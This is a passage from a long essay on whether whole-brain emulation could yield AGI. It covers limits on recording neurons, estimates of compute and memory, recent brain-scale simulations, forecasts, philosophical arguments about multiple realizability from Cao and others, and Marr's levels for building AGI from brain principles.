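No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in *C. elegans*. In mice the record is about one million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. These recordings usually sample each neuron between 1 and 30 times a second, too slowly to catch single spikes, and they last from minutes to hours. Most also require the animal's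 head to stay still.

The larval zebrafish tops the list because it is small and transparent. A mammal's brain scatters light, so a microscope at the surface can image only to a depth of roughly a millimetre, which is enough to see through most of a mouse's cortex. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long, and most of its cortex lies hidden in folds. Brighter light reaches a little deeper but also heats the tissue, and a rise of a few degrees changes how neurons behave and can kill them.

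Electrodes can go deeper, but they take up space. An electrode can separate the spikes of individual neurons only within roughly 50 to 100 micrometres. The shaft of a Neuropixels probe, a widely used silicon electrode, is about 70 micrometres wide and 24 thick. If a surgeon inserted one every 100 micrometres to reach all the neurons in a region, the shafts would displace about a sixth of the tissue. The signals would also have to leave the head. Even if the electrodes sent only one bit per neuron every millisecond, to show whether it had fired, 86 billion neurons would produce about 11 terabytes of data a second.

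Some of these limits may ease. Voltage imaging, which uses molecules whose brightness changes with a neuron's voltage, is fast enough to detect spikes, and since 2008 it has gone from recording hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands. Zanichelli and colleagues describe reaching 100 million neurons, enough to cover a whole mouse brain, as a major challenge for the next decade, and think that physical limits may eventually stop further growth. They expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. In humans the problem is also ethical, since doctors place electrodes inside people's heads only for medical reasons and only in small areas.

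One proposal is to emulate a larger brain without recording its activity. Researchers would record neural activity in small animals, map the brains of those same animals, and learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour. They would then apply this to a map of the larger brain. Mapping does not face the same physical limits as recording, because fixed tissue can be kept in a laboratory for years. But nobody yet knows how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. If that turns out to be impossible, a human emulation will lack the data it needs, however cheap mapping becomes.

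### How many calculations a second

Estimates of the computing power required differ enormously, partly because they are based on different levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives about 10¹⁸ operations a second for a whole brain of spiking point neurons, 10²² for multicompartment neurons with ion channels, and 10²⁵ for a model that also tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, and put the probability that it would take more than 10²¹ at below 10 per cent.

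Part of the gap comes from how operations are counted. In one of his methods, Carlsmith counts a synapse only when a spike passes through it. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. A program that updated 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10¹⁸ operations a second, the same as the roadmap's figure for point neurons.

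The two estimates also measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks with the right software, which might not exist yet. The roadmap's figures are for a program that copies the brain's parts and so cannot take shortcuts. Carlsmith's low figure is therefore more relevant to building AGI from principles than to copying a brain.

The 2025 report supports a figure between the two for simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second, depending on whether the modeller uses a point neuron or one with five compartments, and between 15 and 30 kilobytes of memory. Suppose that a human neuron takes the same. For 86 billion neurons, the calculation is

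- 86 × 10⁹ × 0.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at the low end, and 86 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ at the high end;
- 86 × 10⁹ × 15 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 petabytes of memory at the low end, and 86 × 10⁹ × 30 kilobytes ≈ 2.6 petabytes at the high end.

The largest supercomputers already exceed the first range. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, has a theoretical peak of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Simulating more biological detail would require far more computing power. At 10²² operations a second, a single brain would need the combined peak speed of about 3,700 LineShines, and at 10²⁵ about 3.7 million. Whether computing is an obstacle therefore depends on how much detail a copy needs, which can't be determined from estimates of computing requirements.

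### Why memory runs out first

Memory limits brain simulation more than computing speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single recent graphics processor, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, can perform the 10¹⁴ operations a second that a whole mouse brain might need, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, while the mouse model needs one to two terabytes. By the same reckoning, a human brain would take 260 to 3,400 of these chips for the arithmetic, but 4,500 to 9,000 to store the model.

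Most of this memory is used for synapses. A simple point neuron takes only a few numbers to describe, but the program also has to store the target, strength and delay of every connection. At four bytes per number, 100 trillion synapses take up 1.2 petabytes, not counting the neurons themselves.

The computer then has to move these numbers around, which can take longer than calculating with them. When a neuron fires, the program looks up thousands of connections scattered through memory and does only a simple sum for each, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. If the target neuron is on another machine, the spike also has to cross a network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a simulation of 86 billion neurons on LineShine. The average message was 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sending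 the messages separately would have used only about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity.

Feng and colleagues grouped messages that were travelling the same way. Because real spikes take time to travel along axons, the program could also send a spike several simulated milliseconds before it was due, while the processors were busy with other work. These changes made the simulation between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard methods. The final program still sustained only 24.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 18,432 nodes, about 1 per cent of their theoretical maximum. The complete model would not fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, close to the top of the range calculated above.

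They also found a way to save memory that would not work for a copy of a real brain. Because their program draws each neuron's connections at random, it can discard them and generate them again from the same starting number whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 per cent of the original. A real brain's connections follow no such formula. Their strengths depend partly on what the person has learned and would keep changing in a copy that went on learning, so the computer would have to store them all.

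### Simulations at the scale of a brain

Several teams have run, or say they could run, models with as many neurons as a large part of a mammal's brain. These models reflect advances in computing, but none copies an individual brain.

The most detailed simulation is of a mouse's cortex, which a team from Japan and the Allen Institute ran in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has 9 million multicompartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. It shows the cortex at rest, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The team used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, about one for every 62 neurons. At that ratio, a human brain would need about 1.4 billion nodes.

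The web article *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* reports that one second of the mouse's brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. Feng and colleagues quote an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the run. If both figures are right, simulating each neuron in real time would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and simulating a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹. That is within a factor of five of the figure the roadmap gave 17 years earlier for the same level of detail. Human neurons are larger than mouse neurons, which would probably raise the total.

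Anton Arkhipov, one of the Allen Institute scientists on the team, told GeekWire that the run was about technical feasibility. He thought similar simulations at the scale of a monkey's brain were within reach, but that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building. The run was also an undemanding test because it simulated the mouse cortex at rest, when the animal had nothing to see or do.

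In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a spiking network of up to 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. They concluded that the supercomputer JUPITER, which they called an upcoming machine, could hold a network matching the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Tangermann overstated this result in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reporting that a team including researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany had demonstrated a network of that size on JUPITER.

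To estimate what larger networks would need, Golosio and colleagues had four processors each build their share of a huge network without building the rest. This method measures the memory and setup time the full network would need, but it simulates no spikes. The network in these tests was also a standard benchmark, with two kinds of neuron connected at random. Their more realistic model, of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, had 4.1 million neurons and took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

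Models with as many neurons as a human brain do exist. Researchers at Fudan University described the first in 2024, with 86 billion neurons and connections estimated from brain scans. Schons reports that it ran at one 120th of the speed of a real brain, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours on some 14,000 graphics processors. At that speed, a simulated worker would take 40 days to do eight hours' work. To fit the model in memory, the team gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the number Schons considers realistic.

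The simulation by Feng and colleagues raised the number of synapses to 100 trillion. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks, gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and used scans of the brain's fibres to decide how likely neurons in one block were to connect to those in another. The program then drew individual connections at random. All the neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models. None of the synapses change through learning, because Feng and colleagues judged that biologists don't know enough to set the learning rules for a whole brain. As a demonstration, they compared the spikes of 5,638 neurons in normal and epileptic versions of the simulation. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations appears not to match the signals in real brain scans.

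Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, asked whether the brain's size or its complexity would be the bigger challenge from then on. Size is no longer the main challenge in simulating point neurons. The physicist Thomas Nowotny, quoted by Tangermann, objected to the JUPITER plan on the grounds that even with models the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". The same objection applies to the simulations that have run since, because their builders had to invent almost every connection.

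### Forecasts and falling prices

Forecasts of when a human emulation might arrive range from a few decades to a century. Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, extrapolated trends in supercomputers, cell types, mapping and recording. He estimated that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034 and of a marmoset brain around 2044, with the human brain probably later. Schons finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

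The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Their median estimates for a successful whole-brain emulation were about 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The median neuroscientist is much more pessimistic than Schons or Igarashi. Part of the difference may be that the survey asked about emulations, which have to behave like the animal, whereas Igarashi predicted when a simulation at cellular detail would become feasible. People who work on brain emulation may also be more hopeful than neuroscientists in general because those who think it hopeless choose other careers.

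Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. Sandberg and Bostrom projected in 2008 that a million-dollar computer would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for their point-neuron model, by about 2019. The first computer to reach that speed on the standard supercomputing test did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. John Ngai, the head of the US government's BRAIN Initiative, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that scientists would have to wait at least five years for technology good enough to start mapping a whole mouse brain. Four years later, the largest efforts were aiming to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain.

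Optimists answer that today's prices are a poor guide to what a project will cost in 20 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map of 1986 to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Experimenters can now record about a hundred times as much data from neurons each second as they could in 2008. Arkhipov told the Allen Institute that knowledge of individual cells' gene activity and electrical properties had improved by orders of magnitude in two decades. Very few people were working directly on emulation while these advances were made, so a large investment might speed up progress considerably.

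The long-run trend in mapping costs would not be fast enough on its own. The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 over 39 years, halving about every five years. At that pace, a map of 86 billion neurons would not fall to $1 billion, or about 1.2 cents per neuron, until the 2090s. But costs can drop suddenly when a new method replaces an old one. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from several million dollars in 2007 to less than $10,000 in 2012, after new machines arrived. Expansion microscopy and automatic proofreading could do something similar for connectomes, in which case a forecast based on the old trend would be far too pessimistic.

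The optimists have a good case that mapping a brain will become affordable, though perhaps not before AGI arrives by other means. They also have a good case that the computing will become affordable, if point neurons or models close to them are detailed enough. Their case is weakest for recording, because the difficulty of getting light, electrodes and data through a living mammal's brain has little to do with price.

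The survey's forecast for *C. elegans* suggests that scale is only part of the problem. The worm has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, a laptop can run a model of it, and experimenters can already record about half of its neurons at once. Yet the median neuroscientist surveyed expected emulating the worm to take another 20 years. If money and machines were the main obstacles, someone should have done it years ago. Researchers still lack information about how the worm's neurons and synapses behave, and more spending on microscopes would provide only some of it.

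## The case that the brain's functional parts cannot be separated from the rest

Modellers usually treat the brain as a network of neurons that processes information, plus a support system of blood vessels, energy supplies and helper cells that keeps the network alive. A computer has its own power supply, so on this view a simulation has to include only the network. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that anyone can draw a line between the network and its support system.

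Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts functionalism, the theory that a state counts as pain or belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn. Functionalists usually conclude that the material doesn't matter, but Cao concludes that few physical systems other than a brain could play the whole role. The more detailed a causal role is, the fewer things can play it, and a neuron's role is very detailed because a neuron does far more than fire spikes. Evolution also made the same molecules serve both metabolism and signalling, so a substitute for one of them would have to do several jobs at once.

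Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts Cao's view with Ned Block's biological theory, on which biology contributes something to consciousness beyond the functions it performs. For Cao, biology matters only because other materials can't perform those functions. Her argument therefore challenges brain emulation even if we care only about what the copy can do.

### Putnam's bet

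Cao argues against multiple realizability, the idea that the same mental state can have different physical bases in different creatures. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in the 1960s. He pointed out that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were one particular physical and chemical state, all these animals would have to share it, and so would any robot or Martian that could feel pain. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some mental states are multiply realizable. His student Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to explain why sciences such as psychology and economics do not reduce to physics.

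The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* separates the claim that mental states do occur in different physical systems from the claim that they could. Brain emulation needs only the second claim, but in a stronger sense than logical possibility. The copy has to be possible under the actual laws of nature, with the time and materials available. Cao disputes multiple realizability in this sense.

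Other philosophers had already begun to doubt Putnam's claim. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suggest that the claim seems obvious largely because philosophers compare the mind to a computer program, which can run on many machines. They reply that a likeness to computing proves little, since digestion also turns an input into an output and nobody concludes that a stomach is a computer. Even if brains do compute, they argue, it doesn't follow that other materials could carry out the same computations.

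The two sides also disagree about which physical differences make two things different realizations of the same function. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, recall Shapiro's example that corkscrews with one handle and corkscrews with two are different realizations because they work by different mechanisms, while corkscrews that differ only in the colour of their plastic are not. *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) makes a similar point with digital and analogue watches, which keep time by different mechanisms. In 2000, Shapiro turned this into a dilemma, which *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) restates. If the realizers do not differ in the properties that let them do the job, they are not really different realizations. If they do, Shapiro doubts that they form a single scientific kind.

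An emulation is supposed to resemble the second plastic corkscrew, in that it keeps the brain's causal organisation down to a chosen level and differs only below it. Emulation could therefore work even if Shapiro is right, but only if a different material can do everything the original did.

### What a neuron's job includes

The more exactly a job is described, the fewer materials can do it. Many materials will make a cup, but far fewer will make one that survives an oven and lets its owner see the tea. Cao thinks that, for the same reason, probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, a green copy of the brain would be impossible, even though colour has nothing to do with how the brain works.

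In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) credits Cao with persuading him that biological details deserve more attention, and gives an example from the biologist Gáspár Jékely. A nervous system could work by broadcasting many chemicals without targeted connections, but probably only in a simple animal that didn't need to react fast. A nervous system with purely electrical connections would be fast, but experience might not easily rewire it. Chemical synapses are reasonably fast and can change, so there may have been few other ways for nervous systems to evolve. A programmer has more options, because a program can store a connection's strength as a number and change it at will.

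How hard it is to copy a neuron also depends on what counts as part of its function. Cao notes that a dendrite's local spikes can release neurotransmitter nearby while rarely, if ever, affecting the cell body. The part that matters may therefore be one dendrite or a group of dendrites, and a device that copied only the spikes leaving the cell body would miss this local release. She also counts changes inside a neuron among its outputs, because they alter how it will respond later. A neuron's surroundings also affect its receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals. Neurons grown in a dish have unusual sets of receptors because they have not been exposed to the growth factors they would encounter in a brain.

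Godfrey-Smith also points to the slow electrical waves that large groups of neurons produce, partly through currents too weak to cause spikes. In an experiment published in 2020, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. The flies' brain activity usually matched the flicker of the large object. When the experimenters associated the small object with reward, by using light to activate a reward circuit, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and their faster brain waves synchronised with its flicker. The result connects these waves to attention but doesn't show that they cause it. Like the synchronised oscillations discussed earlier, the waves should appear without being added separately in a model with the right membrane currents, though perhaps not in one with only spikes and wiring.

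### Molecules with more than one job

Cao's most distinctive evidence concerns molecules that carry signals and also keep the brain alive. Adenosine triphosphate, or ATP, powers the pumps that restore a neuron's ion balance after it fires. Neurons and glia also release ATP as a signal to other cells. Cells break ATP down when they use it, and one product, adenosine, is also a signal. According to a biology textbook from Macmillan, adenosine binds to receptors on nearby neurons and makes them less likely to fire. It builds up during the day, which people feel as tiredness, and the brain clears it during sleep.

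Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine receptors. *Adenosine A2A, but not A1, receptors mediate the arousal effect of caffeine* (2005) reports that caffeine kept normal mice and mice without the A1 receptor awake, but not mice without the A2A receptor. To predict adenosine's effect on a brain, a modeller therefore has to know which cells carry which receptors, as well as the concentration of adenosine.

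Nitric oxide is a gas that widens blood vessels, which brings more blood to active tissue, and it also changes how neurons respond. Because it passes freely through cell membranes, it can affect cells that have no synapse with the cell that released it, so a connectome doesn't show where it goes. Cao cites work by the neuroscientist John Garthwaite and colleagues on nitric oxide signals that travel from blood vessels to axons, through which the vessels influence the neurons they supply.

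Dopamine helps animals learn from rewards and control their attention and actions. It also acts on small blood vessels in the cortex. A model that treats dopamine only as a teaching signal would leave out its effect on the blood supply. The omission matters only if changes in blood flow affect what neurons do, a possibility that Cao explored with the neuroscientist Christopher Moore in 2008.

Engineers normally avoid such arrangements. A computer's power supply provides a steady voltage and carries no data, so a programmer can ignore it. Evolution, however, works by modifying what already exists. Cao explains the result using "generative entrenchment", a term from the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt. A feature is entrenched to the extent that other features depend on it. The foundations of a house are more entrenched than its paint, because a builder can't change them without disturbing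 everything above. Almost every process in a cell needs ATP, so a mutation that replaced it would probably kill the organism, while a mutation that gave it an extra use might help. Each extra use makes ATP harder to replace.

Wimsatt also describes "causal thickets", systems in which levels are no longer distinct and no single scale or perspective is clearly the right one for describing them. He thinks neurophysiology, psychology and social life are mostly thickets. If he is right about neurophysiology, the brain lacks the scale separation that emulation requires, or has it only in places.

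Entrenchment is weaker evidence against emulation than the thicket would be. Entrenchment explains why neither evolution nor a surgeon could easily replace ATP in a living animal, where everything has to keep working during the change. A programmer doesn't have to keep the animal alive. An entrenched feature can also be easy to describe. The genetic code is one of the most entrenched features of life, since nearly every protein depends on it, yet it fits in a table of 64 entries.

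### One chip, or a whole brain

Adenosine poses a problem for the thought experiment in which devices replace a person's neurons one by one. A battery-powered chip that copied a neuron's spikes perfectly would use no ATP and release no adenosine, so the neurons around it would receive a little less. One chip would make no noticeable difference. But if chips replaced most of the neurons in a region, the remaining neurons would lose much of the adenosine that inhibits them and would probably fire too much late in the day.

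The designer could give each chip a store of adenosine and a rule for releasing as much as the old neuron would have. The chip would also need to detect adenosine from other cells and slow down accordingly. Repeating this for every other molecule with a second function would make the chip more and more like a neuron. The designer also couldn't simply substitute a similar chemical. Neurons have receptors for guanosine, a close relative of adenosine, but Cao points out that its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's.

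Alternatively, the designer could change the neighbouring neurons to respond to a radio message from the chip instead. But those neurons exchange adenosine with their own neighbours, which would then need changing too. The changes would spread from cell to cell until they covered the whole brain. Pober and Schwitzgebel, who otherwise favour the view that minds can be made of other materials, think the critics are right here and that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron's inputs and outputs precisely enough.

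Nobody has to preserve the old neighbours when a computer simulates the whole brain. The program contains no adenosine, only a number for its concentration in each small volume of tissue. A simple model might update that number with the rule

dA/dt = p·r − k·A

where A is the concentration, r is the rate at which nearby neurons fire, p is the amount that each spike adds, and k sets how fast the tissue clears it. A sleeping brain could have a larger k than a waking one. The program then subtracts an amount that depends on A from the input to each neuron.

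The point neuron described earlier had an input that would bring its voltage to 20 millivolts above rest and a threshold at 15, and it fired about 36 times a second. If adenosine reduces the input by 2 millivolts, the voltage climbs towards 18. It then takes 20 × ln 6, or about 35.8, milliseconds to reach the threshold, and the neuron fires about 28 times a second. If adenosine reduces the input by 5 millivolts or more, the neuron stops firing. In a model without adenosine, the neuron would keep firing about 36 times a second however long the brain had been awake.

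Tracking adenosine would add little to the memory and computation that a simulation needs. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 1.2 trillion cubes 10 micrometres across, each about the size of a small cell body. Storing a four-byte number for each cube would take 4.8 terabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the 1.2 petabytes needed to describe 100 trillion synapses. Adenosine changes slowly, so the program could update each cube once a second. Ten operations per update would add up to 1.2 × 10¹³ operations a second, less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate for simulating the neurons.

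Measuring the effects would be harder. Researchers would have to find p, k and the strength of adenosine's effect for different kinds of cell. If 100 substances mattered, storing their concentrations in the same way would take 480 terabytes, still less than half the memory for the synapses. But 100 substances form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might interact. The entanglement Cao describes would then greatly increase the experimental work while adding modestly to the computation.

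### When a high price becomes an impossibility

The adenosine calculation assumes that a cell responds to the concentration around it and that the positions of individual molecules don't matter. Cao's reply to those who think a computer can simulate anything begins with cases where these positions do matter. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. A computer might be able to perform any calculation in theory, but a simulation that is enough orders of magnitude less efficient than the original may be physically impossible in the time and space available. Cao compares this with "quantum supremacy", where a quantum computer quickly does a calculation that would take an ordinary one impractically long.

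Speed is also part of many functions. Someone who takes an hour to notice a red light can't drive. Godfrey-Smith quotes Block, who doubts that a chip could simulate the slow spread of chemicals between cells, or the direct channels through which molecules pass from one neuron to another, "in real time in a small space". Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, adds that neurons influence one another through the brain's electric field. He allows that a model might include this influence, but thinks true equivalence is impossible because the model would also have to match the brain's running time.

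The philosopher Paul Thagard based his 2022 argument on energy use. Real information processing uses energy, and the amount depends on the material doing the processing. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest supercomputers draw tens of megawatts. Godfrey-Smith argued in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that the activity that keeps cells alive may itself matter to having a mind.

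These limits are more serious for a chip inside a skull, which has to fit among living cells and keep up with them, than for a computer that fills a building. A whole-brain simulation could run in a simulated world slowed down by the same factor, so the copy would still notice a simulated red light in time. It could also prove theorems slowly. Its slowness might make it a poor product, but would not alone make it incapable of the work.

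The computing power needed depends on how finely a simulation must track the chemistry. Storing one adenosine value per cell-sized cube adds almost nothing. On the 2008 roadmap's figures, tracking small molecules throughout every neuron would take millions of supercomputers, and tracking individual molecules would take far more. Cao's examples show that a faithful model should include adenosine, nitric oxide and dopamine, but not that it must track them molecule by molecule. The physical impossibility she describes depends on the model needing something close to that level of detail.

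A commenter in a forum thread on *No software/hardware separation in the brain* goes further and suggests that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, or that a little extra code could replace whatever useful work it does. The commenter asks critics to show that such a mechanism plays a major part in the brain's computation. There is some evidence for adenosine. Medical Xpress (2009) reports an experiment with mice that lacked functioning adenosine receptors. When rested, they made almost no errors on a maze test, as normal mice did, but when short of sleep they made significantly more errors than equally sleep-deprived normal mice.

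The experimenters separated two of adenosine's jobs, at least roughly. The mice could still use ATP for energy, but their neurons no longer received part of adenosine's signal. That signal seems to matter little for a rested animal's performance in a maze and more for coping with long periods awake. A brief test of a simulated brain might therefore not reveal that adenosine was missing. But one task is limited evidence, and mice that grow up without a receptor may compensate for its absence.

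### Compensation and patterns that last

The philosophers Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett reply to critics of multiple realizability that two systems can perform the same function because the differences between them cancel out. In a point neuron, for example, the voltage settles at the membrane resistance times the input current, so a neuron with twice the resistance can reach the same voltage with half the current. A resistance of 100 megohms and a current of 0.2 nanoamperes give 20 millivolts, and so do 200 megohms and 0.1 nanoamperes.

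But resistance also affects how quickly the neuron responds. The time constant is the resistance times the capacitance, so doubling the resistance raises it from 20 to 40 milliseconds. The neuron then takes about 55 milliseconds to reach its threshold and fires 18 times a second instead of 36. To restore the rate, the designer must also halve the capacitance. A cell with half as much membrane has twice the resistance and half the capacitance, so it fires exactly as the larger cell does when given half the current.

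Each extra job a part does adds a condition that a substitute must meet. Cao's point about molecules with several roles rests on this. A chemist might find a substance that replaces ATP as fuel, but not one that also breaks down into something with all of adenosine's effects. A programmer has an easier task because separate variables, each with its own rule, can represent fuel and signal. Compensation is therefore a better defence of a software copy than of a brain built from other chemicals. Cao also limits her argument to Putnam and Fodor's version of multiple realizability, in which the realizers share a functional organisation. She leaves aside broader definitions that allow the organisation to differ.

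People can also recover an ability after a brain injury because other neural structures take over, an example of what biologists call degeneracy. The philosopher Terence Horgan has suggested that even one person, at one moment, might be able to have the same mental state in several physically different ways. So brains tolerate many internal differences, but all of these alternatives are made of living neurons.

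The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta starts from the fact that cells constantly replace their material. In her 2018 review of a book by Polger and Shapiro, she compares the brain to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while different air passes through it. A scientist who followed each parcel of air would have trouble seeing the spiral. She thinks the patterns that matter in a brain may likewise appear at a middle level, above individual cells and small circuits, and stay the same while the finer details change. She accepts that living material is crucial to how brains work, but holds that many different physical systems can still perform the same function.

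Cao agrees that such middle-level descriptions would be valuable but doubts that they are likely to exist. The replacement of molecules shows that it makes no difference which particular ATP molecule a neuron uses. That helps a modeller who wants to track concentrations, but it doesn't settle their disagreement, because it doesn't show that a neuron could work without ATP or that a much simpler description of whole circuits would predict what a brain does.

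### The same mental states or the same abilities

Cao's doubts are strongest about the full collection of mental states that a normal animal has in ordinary life. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer functional properties matter for them. Her examples are artificial neural networks that perform some vision and hearing tasks and whose internal responses partly resemble the brain's. She considers them relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow abilities.

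She also argues that some philosophers confuse the output of problem solving with the process. They say that problem solving must be multiply realizable because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it. A chess program can announce its move in a voice or with a pattern of pixels because people can translate either into a move on the board. We can't tell from this whether the program chose the move as a human player would. Her argument defends her claim about mental states, but for AGI it doesn't matter how the machine finds a good move.

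Godfrey-Smith's disagreement with Chalmers depends on the same distinction. Godfrey-Smith rejects the idea of a perfect functional duplicate because functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process in the copy takes a millisecond longer, the copy differs slightly from the original. Chalmers replies that the brain is itself noisy, so a copy need only stay within the range of the brain's own variation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons change as they work, so small differences compound over time.

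Chalmers is more convincing about abilities, because two people with the same training can come to think differently over the years and both remain good engineers. Godfrey-Smith's point counts more against preserving one person's exact experience, which was his subject. He also accepts that a computer designed like today's might still reproduce everything important.

Pelczar takes the emphasis on inputs and outputs furthest, holding that any system with the same inputs and outputs as a person's brain has the same beliefs and other cognitive properties, whatever happens in between. An extreme example is Blockhead, Block's imagined machine that looks up every response in a vast table. Cao says that Blockhead could not exist under the actual laws of nature, and a simple calculation supports her. If the machine received just one of ten possible inputs each second, a table covering every possible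 minute would need 10⁶⁰ entries, but the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

The argument does leave room for systems that are not copies of people. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that the failure of exact human duplicates in silicon wouldn't rule out a different kind of conscious mind there. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) describe artificial neural networks, which use neither ATP nor adenosine, as the most plausible man-made realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far.

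People who hope to reach AGI by copying a brain can make less use of this freedom. They chose copying to avoid having to understand how intelligence arises. Without that understanding, they can't tell which of adenosine's effects contribute to a person's abilities and which only make the person tired, so they have to include every effect that might matter. An engineer who knew what the brain's processes achieve could leave most of them out.

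## The case that general intelligence needs the brain's principles and not its details

Someone copying a brain has to include dopamine's effect on blood vessels as well as its role in learning, unless they can show that the blood vessels make no difference. An engineer who only wants a machine that learns from rewards can start from the signal that dopamine seems to carry:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

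Here V is the total reward the learner expects from a situation onwards, r is the reward it has just received, and δ (delta) is the error in its prediction. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. At first the learner expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the learner corrects half of each error, it expects 0.5 after one trial, 0.75 after two and about 0.97 after five. By then the juice produces little error, and the large error comes when the light appears. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −0.97.

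Some dopamine neurons respond in much this way. But the computer scientist Richard Sutton published the method, called temporal-difference learning, in 1988, nearly a decade before neuroscientists matched it to recordings of these neurons. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how the AI company DeepMind combined learning of this kind with an imitation of the way the brain replays past experiences. The resulting program, announced in 2013, learned to play Atari video games without simulating dopamine or blood vessels.

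### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a brain, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes as questions. The computational level is the question of what problem the brain is solving, the algorithmic level is what procedure it uses and how it represents information, and the implementation level is how the physical brain carries out that procedure. In the juice example, the problem is to predict reward, the algorithm is the rule for δ, and the implementation is a set of dopamine neurons and the synapses they affect.

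People who want to build AGI from principles think intelligence lies in the upper two levels. In their view, a machine that solved the same problems as the brain by a good enough procedure would be intelligent, whatever it was made of. Some want to keep the brain's own algorithms. Others want to keep only the problems and let engineers find their own solutions, as most AI developers do.

An engineer who ignores Marr's implementation level can't ignore everything small, because the levels don't correspond to physical size. The rule by which a synapse changes its strength, for example, is part of the brain's learning algorithm, even though molecules carry it out. The engineer has to know which small processes are part of the algorithm, and a microscope image doesn't show that.

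Mineault and colleagues raised this difficulty when they asked which features of the brain could make AI safer. They expect detailed simulation to be many years away and very inefficient. But they warn that committing strongly to either of the upper levels may miss crucial details, because it is hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter. They recommend research at all three levels.

### The Whole Brain Architecture approach

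Since 2015, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo has promoted a plan to build AGI from machine-learning modules arranged like the parts of a brain. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) argues that staying close to the brain narrows the search for a working design. Engineers can combine learning methods in far too many ways to try them all, and the brain is one combination that works.

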